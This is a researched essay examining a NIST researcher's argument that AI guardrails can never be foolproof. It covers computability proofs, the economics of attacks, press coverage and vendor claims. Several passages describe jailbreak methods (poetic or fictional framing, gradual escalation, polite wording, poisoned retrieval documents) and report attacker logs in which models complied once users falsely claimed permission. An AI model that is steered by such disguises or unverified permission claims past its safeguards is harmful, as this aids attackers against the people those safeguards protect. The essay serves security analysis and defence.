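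But a guard can still block everything harmful under an undecidable policy by rejecting whatever it can't show to be safe. Pérez-Acle used an argument much like Chaitin's to prove that such a guard always rejects something harmless. For any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for evidence that the rules approve it and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. The rules can't approve this program, because approval would make it unsafe. So it never performs that action, and it is a safe program that the rules don't approve. It is longer than the code that checks the rules by only a fixed amount, which was 938–949 characters in four small examples.

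A guard for an undecidable policy must therefore let some harmful texts through or block some harmless ones. Vassilev's claim becomes correct for these policies if we add the condition that the system must accept everything acceptable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains the same result for guardrails placed between a language model and a computer. It also proves that no finite blacklist can cover all the dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many. This result matches Vassilev's phrase "no finite set of guardrails" if each guardrail blocks a single item, but one guardrail can block infinitely many.

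Amer and colleagues showed that, for any given pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of the outputs as desired. Their theorem therefore sets no minimum for how often a guard makes mistakes in ordinary use. For outputs of limited length, a perfect guard always exists, but if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can construct one for every length limit.

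They also found a perfect guardrail for a different task. A monitor can watch a program while it runs and stop it just before it performs any action on a forbidden list. It makes no mistakes if it sees every action and can stop each one. Vassilev's definition of guardrails includes safety interlocks, which work this way, so his conclusion is too broad even for systems that run arbitrary programs. But the monitor has to know which actions are harmful, and it doesn't help if the harm lies in the meaning of a text that the system delivers to a person.

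Real computers are finite, which removes undecidability. If programs may run for at most *T* steps, a checker can always find out whether a program misbehaves by running it for *T* steps. But Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can finish in far fewer steps on every program. An attacker can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker answers early, it is wrong about that program. In tests on 2.2 million random programs, by contrast, a check of 128 steps missed no unsafe program. The difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the checker, which are also Vassilev's concern.

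Some of these results support the "no proof" reading better than the "never" reading. Vassilev told NIST that nobody can ever claim to be robust against all adversarial prompts. Amer and colleagues proved that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no single algorithm can determine for every guard, given its code, whether it blocks them all. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorems of Rice and Gödel to argue that nobody can have a general method for verifying the alignment of an advanced system. But a developer doesn't need a general method, and it may still be possible to prove that a particular guard works, as with the word filter.

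### The argument from ambiguous language

Vassilev's other argument, which doesn't depend on Gödel, is that guardrails have to interpret what a prompt means, and attackers can make the meaning uncertain. They can write a request as a poem, place it in a fictional or professional scenario, or escalate a conversation gradually by referring back to the model's own replies. They can use extremely polite wording, which contains no suspicious words. If a system retrieves documents, they can plant confusing material in them. Vassilev wrote that if the rules are finite and language is "infinitely ambiguous," the ways to hide harmful intent are effectively limitless.

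This argument addresses the right question, which is whether a guardrail can recognize a forbidden request. But it is not a proof, because an unlimited number of disguises doesn't mean that any of them works against every guardrail. A filter may recognize a whole family of disguises by a shared feature, or it may refuse unclear requests.

One of his examples does lead to a strict limit. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a history question, a cryptography student's question, or a request for attack instructions. If a student and a thief both send exactly this sentence, a guardrail that sees nothing else can't treat them differently, whatever its rules or computing power. If the policy is to help the student and refuse the thief, the guardrail must fail with one of them.

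A developer can reduce the damage without knowing the user's intent. The system can explain the history and general principles, which may satisfy the student without helping the thief much, or it can ask for evidence of who the user is. These measures work less well for subjects where a legitimate researcher needs the same details as an attacker.

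## His advice, and how the press and practitioners responded

In his advice, Vassilev assumes that organizations will keep using AI and that some attacks will succeed. After the 2024 report came out, he told Orange's magazine that training data should be as clean as possible, though he admitted this is not always feasible for large datasets. He also recommended monitoring a system while it runs, planning in advance how to respond to an attack, and quickly retraining a compromised model.

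In March 2025 he told Nextgov/FCW that because AI-specific mitigations have theoretical limits, organizations should also protect their models, and the computers that run them, with conventional security practices. He advised them to set a "risk budget", the amount of risk they are willing to accept, and plan how to recover from a breach. For example, a company might accept an occasional bad answer from an assistant that summarizes public documents, but very little risk from one that can send payments.

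Vassilev gave more specific advice in his slides that May. He recommended scanning models before use, because many AI projects start from a downloaded model and some common file formats can run hidden code when a user opens the file. The scan can find hidden code, but he called the numbers inside a model "meaningless to scan" because by themselves they reveal nothing about its behavior. He also recommended publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the content, with each web address in a dataset. If someone buys an expired address and changes the page, the fingerprint no longer matches and the user can discard the page. Nobody has to recognize malicious content for this to work, but it doesn't help if the page was already malicious when the publisher took the fingerprint.

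### Making attacks too expensive

In June 2026, NIST presented Vassilev's proof as a reason to give up "one and done" security. Vassilev recommended that red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, constantly search for new adversarial prompts, and that developers keep updating the guardrails to block those prompts. He also advised organizations to limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. The goal, he said, is for "the cost of finding new exploits" to exceed attackers' resources.

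Vassilev's goal is weaker than a guarantee that no adversarial prompt works, because it allows some to work if finding them costs attackers too much. Whether a system meets the goal therefore depends on the attackers' money and motives as well as on the defense.

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents and one in 30 succeeds, about the success rate in the 2025 competition to attack AI agents. A success then costs $3 on average. If better guardrails reduce the rate to one in 30,000, the average cost rises to $3,000. An attacker who expects to gain $1,000 from a success then has no financial reason to try, although a lucky one could still succeed on the first attempt.

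An intelligence service can easily afford $3,000 and doesn't need to make a profit. Vassilev compared the prompts that remain after hardening to zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the defenders don't know about. He said that finding and using such flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a nation-state. By that comparison, even successful hardening could leave an AI system open to the best-funded attackers.

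Automation can also make the attack profitable again. If software cuts the cost of an attempt to one cent, the average success costs $300. In a draft on AI security policy, security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), described AI models as very effective at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and judged that the situation favors attackers for now. He was writing about flaws in ordinary software, but attackers can also automate writing and testing prompts.

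Some attackers don't need automation. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* describes an August 2026 analysis of prompt logs recovered from attackers' computers, done by Talos, the security research group at the technology company Cisco. Most of the time, the attackers claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated tricks. Convective sells AI consulting and has an interest in the problem, but if the logs are typical, many attacks still take almost no effort.

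Attackers can also spread the cost over many targets. An exploit that costs $3,000 to find and earns $1,000 per victim becomes profitable with the fourth victim. Vassilev warned that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system with the same weakness. Companies that build on the same model may share many weaknesses, so an attacker can gain more than the cost of attacking one of them suggests.

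How much harder red teaming makes attacks depends on how many prompts each fix blocks. If a model has a million separate weaknesses and the red team fixes a thousand, an attacker who finds one of the million at random has a 99.9% chance that it still works. The defender does much better if each fix also blocks related prompts, or if attackers tend to find the same weaknesses as the red team. In the preprint of the proof, Vassilev wrote only that updating a policy with newly found prompts "may be effective," and the theorem doesn't show how to do this.

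Organizations also have trouble telling whether they have reached the goal. If a red team breaks a system for $20,000, attackers can probably do so for a similar amount. If the red team fails, an attack may cost more, or the team may have missed something easy. *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) warns that there is no "security meter" for AI and advises managing risk through good assurance processes.

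Limiting the damage is more dependable because it doesn't require estimating attackers' costs. No prompt can make an agent send money if the agent has no access to the payment system.

The long record of broken defenses is enough to justify this advice without the 2026 proof. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* reported in January 2024 that NIST already wanted organizations to monitor their systems continuously and avoid a false sense of security.

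### What the press made of the 2024 release

In the summary at the top of its January 2024 release, NIST wrote that no foolproof method existed "as yet," but it left out that qualifier in the first sentence of the text, writing that "there's no foolproof defense" for developers to use. The Australian outlet iTnews quoted that sentence in *AI isn't secure, says America's NIST* and added "at the moment," which again limited the claim to the present. iTnews also described the release as a warning against accepting vendors' claims about AI security. NIST's warning was narrower and applied to people who claim to have a foolproof method.

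The full headline of ITPro's *Hackers are deliberately "poisoning" AI systems to make them malfunction* ended "and there's no way to defend against it." The subheading said there was no "surefire" way, and the article said there was no foolproof one. Someone who read only the headline would conclude that no defenses exist, although NIST had published a catalogue of them. ITPro also wrote that poisoning attacks were growing in intensity and scale, which is not in the release. StateScoop's *Why researchers are worried about hackable AI*, which introduces a podcast interview with Vassilev, paraphrases him as saying that there is "no real defense" against data poisoning.

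SecurityWeek's *NIST: No Silver Bullet Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* used NIST's own wording that there is "currently" no foolproof method of defending AI against attacks. But it swapped the report's definitions of predictive and generative AI, describing predictive AI as creating new content and generative AI as forecasting from historical data.

The PYMNTS headline *NIST Says Defending AI Systems From Cyberattacks 'Hasn't Been Solved'* altered a quotation from Vassilev, who had said that theoretical problems "haven't been solved yet." It applied the phrase to defending AI systems in general and dropped the "yet." PYMNTS also wrote "sandbox hackers" where the report has black-box attackers, who can use a system but know little or nothing about how it works inside. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running untrusted software.

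Help Net Security's *Securing AI systems against evasion, poisoning, and abuse* printed the snake oil quotation without naming Vassilev. The quotation followed one from his coauthor Alina Oprea and ended with "he concluded," so readers could not tell who had said it.

GovCIO Media & Research covered the same release under a hopeful headline and said NIST's guidance could "significantly reduce" threats. It also interviewed Elham Tabassi, then NIST's chief AI adviser, who said the report gives clear information about the limitations of many mitigations. This article reflected the release more accurately than ITPro's headline did, because an incomplete defense can still reduce risk.

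Four of the six news articles printed the snake oil quotation. The coverage made Vassilev's claim widely known, but none of the articles explained which theoretical problems he meant or asked an outside researcher whether those problems were really unsolved. Coverage of the 2025 edition was sometimes more measured. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* didn't use "foolproof" or "snake oil" in its headline, and it reported that NIST was asking researchers for better mitigations.

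### Practitioners' reactions

Joseph Thacker, principal AI engineer at the software security company AppOmni, called the report the best AI security publication he had seen. He praised it for its depth and for naming parts of prompt injection that had lacked good labels, and said its authors made clear that the problem was not solved. He planned to give its glossary to language models when writing about AI security, so that he and the model would use the same definitions. Help Net Security and SecurityWeek printed almost identical versions of the same statement from him.

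Troy Batterberry, chief executive of EchoMark, which protects sensitive documents with invisible watermarks, told SecurityWeek that the report underscored that there is "no one-size-fits-all solution." That is a weaker claim than NIST's, because each system could still have a complete defense even if different systems need different ones.

Matthew Rosenquist, chief information security officer at Eclipz.io, had a more substantial objection. He told Help Net Security that the report was a great start but left out the most significant risks, which come from how organizations implement AI systems. He said most exploited vulnerabilities in encryption tools are in insecure implementations, not in the algorithms, and he expected the same of AI. This usefully corrects Vassilev's comparison with cryptography, since products could still be badly built even if the theoretical problems were solved.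 It doesn't contradict Vassilev's main point, and Vassilev's 2025 advice to use traditional security measures addresses the same risk.

Software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that Vassilev and colleagues had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The difference matters when judging defenses, because some, such as CaMeL, address prompt injection but not jailbreaks. The 2025 edition fits Willison's distinction better because, according to Nextgov/FCW, it listed "direct prompting" and indirect prompt injection, which comes through a document, as separate threats.

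As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly disputed the snake oil remark. When Schneier (2025) posted about the new edition on his blog, reader Clive Robinson doubted that its taxonomy would last, because he expected current language models to prove a dead end, but he didn't argue that anyone had solved how to secure them. The lack of dissent is only weak evidence for Vassilev, because disputing the remark would require arguing that the theoretical problems are solved, and security companies can do good business without making that argument.

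### The response to the proof

The claim in the 2026 proof was stronger, but early coverage was no more critical. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reported the conclusion as established, as NIST had done, and quoted no critic. The article also repeated Vassilev's description of Gödel's work, that adding statements to resolve contradictions leads to new ones. But Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems, which have no contradictions.

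As further support, Help Net Security cited a Stanford laboratory's finding that fine-tuning attacks bypassed the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and of GPT-4o in 57%. These attacks change the model itself by training it further, so they show that safety training is fragile but are not evidence about attacks made through prompts. The article also quoted Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of 1Password, who wanted every change to a model, prompt or agent to trigger a set of test attacks automatically. She said this in March, before the final paper came out.

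CADE was more careful in *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails*, writing that the study "argues" that no finite set of rules can fully protect AI systems.

Disesdi Shoshana Cox, a consultant who writes the newsletter Angles of Attack, went much further than Vassilev. In *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work* (2026), Cox called AI "unsecurable through guardrails" and declared the argument over. Cox also called current AI red teaming "worthless security theater" and recommended continuous monitoring based on threat modeling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how).

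Vassilev's proof doesn't support this combination of views. He counts monitoring, auditing and logging as guardrails, so if his theorem showed that guardrails can't work, it would also rule out Cox's alternative. Vassilev's first recommendation is red teaming, which Cox rejects. Cox does make one practical objection that applies to Vassilev's advice. Attackers can slightly change a published test prompt, which gives them a better starting point than guessing. Red teams can reduce this risk by keeping new prompts private until developers have fixed the weakness, and by checking that the fix also stops close variants.

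The security company Check Point used the proof to argue for the red teaming that Cox dismissed. It wrote that the result makes "permanent assurance the wrong objective" but doesn't make guardrails pointless. It advised customers to repeat successful attacks after each fix, keep them as tests for later versions, and test an agent with access to customer records more thoroughly than an internal summarization tool. Its article ends by promoting its own red teaming service.

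Check Point's reading is closer to Vassilev's. Its best argument, which doesn't depend on Gödel's work, is that a test result applies to one version of a system, and companies keep changing their models, instructions, data sources and tools. Even a system with perfect guardrails today would need new tests after such changes.

### Who gains from the claim

NIST's 2024 release and the report's title page both listed Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, two of Vassilev's co-authors, as working for the security company Robust Intelligence. The 2025 edition listed both at Cisco, which also sells security products. Their employers could gain from greater concern about attacks, but nothing in the public record shows that this influenced the report. Much of its evidence comes from published research that readers can check, and admitting that no defense is complete also limits what these companies can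 promise.

The claim is especially convenient for companies that sell testing, because customers who can never be sure a system is secure have a reason to keep paying for tests. CovertSwarm, a security testing company, told readers that Vassilev's finding was "not a vendor claim" but a mathematical proof, with consequences for organizations that considered their AI governance work done. Cox's article advertises the author's own training course as "NIST-valid" and mathematically sound. The proof doesn't show that any particular course or testing service works.

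Sellers of AI security now accuse each other of selling "snake oil". Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) criticizes vendors who present coverage of a framework, such as the OWASP Top 10 list of common risks, as protection. Gray Swan sells AI security itself, but the criticism is fair, because a product can have a feature for every item on a list and still stop few attacks.

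Vassilev's remark condemns fewer sales claims than this, even together with NIST's broader warning about foolproof methods. Typical sales claims compare with that warning as follows:

| Sales claim | Does the warning apply? | What a buyer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Stops every attack" | Yes | Under what assumptions, and where is the proof? |
| "Blocked 98% of attacks in our test" | No | Who chose the attacks, could the attackers adapt, and how many harmless requests did it block? |
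| "Proven against changes up to a stated size" | No | Are real attackers likely to stay within that size? |
| "Covers every risk on a standard list" | Only if the seller means full protection | How well does it work against each risk? |
| "Continuous testing finds weaknesses" | No, unless the seller promises to find them all | How many did it find, and did the fixes hold? |

Buyers can check some of these claims themselves with Dioptra, free NIST software for testing how well an AI system withstands different attacks. They could repeat a vendor's test or try attacks that the vendor left out.
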